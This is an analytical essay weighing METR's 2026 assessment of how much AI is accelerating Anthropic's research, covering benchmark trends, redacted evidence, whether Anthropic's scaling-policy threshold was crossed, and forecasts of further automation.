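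The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7x rose to 1.9x when recent internal models were added. From released models alone, one could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

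The finding is a trend, so only an error in AECI that changes over time would distort it. As models approach the top scores on the underlying benchmarks, the index may miss some of their improvement, which would make the recent pace look slower than it was.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the causes. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had saved a day or two of work on each, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

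If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, and other factors have multiplied it by 1.2. The same calculation gives an AI multiplier of about 1.2 at METR's lower figure of 1.3x, and about 2.1 at 3x. These multipliers exclude the speedup AI was already providing before October 2025, so the full effect compared with having no AI would be larger.

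Epoch AI provides an outside check on the acceleration, but not on its cause. Using data from 2023 onwards, it found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures of AI capabilities. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a new training method can apparently double the pace of progress even if AI does none of the research. Reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration that began in late 2025. But a later improvement in training could have had a similar effect, and an outsider would have trouble distinguishing it from the automation of research.

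Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

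That reason is plausible, because a list of what is speeding up Anthropic's research would be very useful to a competitor. But much of the redacted material is about what caused the speedup. Readers can therefore examine, at least in outline, the case that progress has sped up, but they mostly have to take the 80% on trust.

The redacted evidence may not be decisive. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could print, but METR writes that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

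METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. It's reasonable to wonder why, but the cancellation has little bearing on how fast the models are improving.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. None of this gives METR an obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased them toward finding one.

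News coverage adds no further support for METR's number, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and the other pieces above all took "twice as fast" from the same report. Chan and Huamani also changed the baseline slightly. They compare the pace with a year earlier, whereas METR compared it with a 19-month period.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in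 computing or other inputs.

Anthropic's public statements placed it increasingly close to the threshold during 2026. Benzinga (2026) reported that, in its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

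METR could compare the public and private versions of the August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

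The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore an honest summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it was also selective, because a reader of the public report could have imagined 1.3x as easily as 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

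The prospectus is weaker evidence than its legal status suggests. Investors can sue over false statements in it, but "may imminently meet" would be hard to prove false, even if Anthropic never meets the threshold. The wording would be a problem mainly if Anthropic had already concluded that it had crossed the threshold, so the sentence is modest evidence that it hadn't reached that conclusion.

Cotra did reach that conclusion after reading METR's public report. She works at METR but wasn't part of this project and hadn't seen the unredacted version, so her view is an interpretation of the same evidence rather than a second measurement. The wording of the threshold supports her conclusion. "Plausibly attributable" is a weak requirement, and METR's guess of 80% meets it. And if Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubled pace, a company that thinks it may imminently reach that pace is close to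 meeting the condition.

The baseline is the weakest part of her argument. The policy compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used a period that it warns may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be a 1.7x increase under the policy. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy covers overall capabilities.

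Her reading is still slightly more likely right than wrong, mostly because "expect" makes the threshold easier to meet. But METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is far too wide to distinguish a company that has just crossed the threshold from one that will cross it in a few months.

### Forecasts built on the assessment

Cotra also estimates how much AI must speed up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Better algorithms are only one part of progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to finding better algorithms, so in a simple model labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of the speed-up needed today to about 10x.

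She notes that this lines up surprisingly well with the 12x in the Slack polls. The match is less impressive than it looks, because METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, and 7x or 15x would have seemed to fit too. The rise from 4x in March to 12x in October can't be treated as a trend, since the company asked different questions about different models. Redwood Research's formula, which is similar to Cotra's but leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, needs only 5.3x for the same doubling.

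Some forecasts go much further. Cotra says that, by a naive extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Readers can't check that forecast without knowing what counts as "leading".

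All of this depends on whether AI's help grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Cotra's argument implies that the help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. One year at about double speed could be the start of an explosion, or progress could be about to level off at the new rate.

The evidence on automation is mixed. In April, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open AI safety problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to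 the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, and METR published no forecasts for future models. The forecasts that start from METR's estimate are not additional evidence of the current speedup. If the true figure is 1.3x, most of their dates are much too early.

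### Three claims of rising strength

1. *By mid-2026, AI was helping many of Anthropic's research staff finish their work faster.* The evidence supports this well. The company's polls probably err on the high side and METR's follow-up trial on the low side, and both point to some speed-up. Its size is much less certain, and 4x is probably too high as a measure of value.

2. *In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI was the main cause.* This is the strongest of the three that the evidence supports, and it needs a "probably" in each half. Readers can see some of the benchmark evidence for the faster pace, though 1.3x would also fit. The claim about the cause relies mostly on METR's judgment of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

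3. *AI alone has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, and the gains are compounding.* The evidence doesn't support this yet. METR's central figures imply that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 since October 2025, and only on tasks with clear answers. To show compounding, METR would have to repeat the measurement and find that the pace had risen again.
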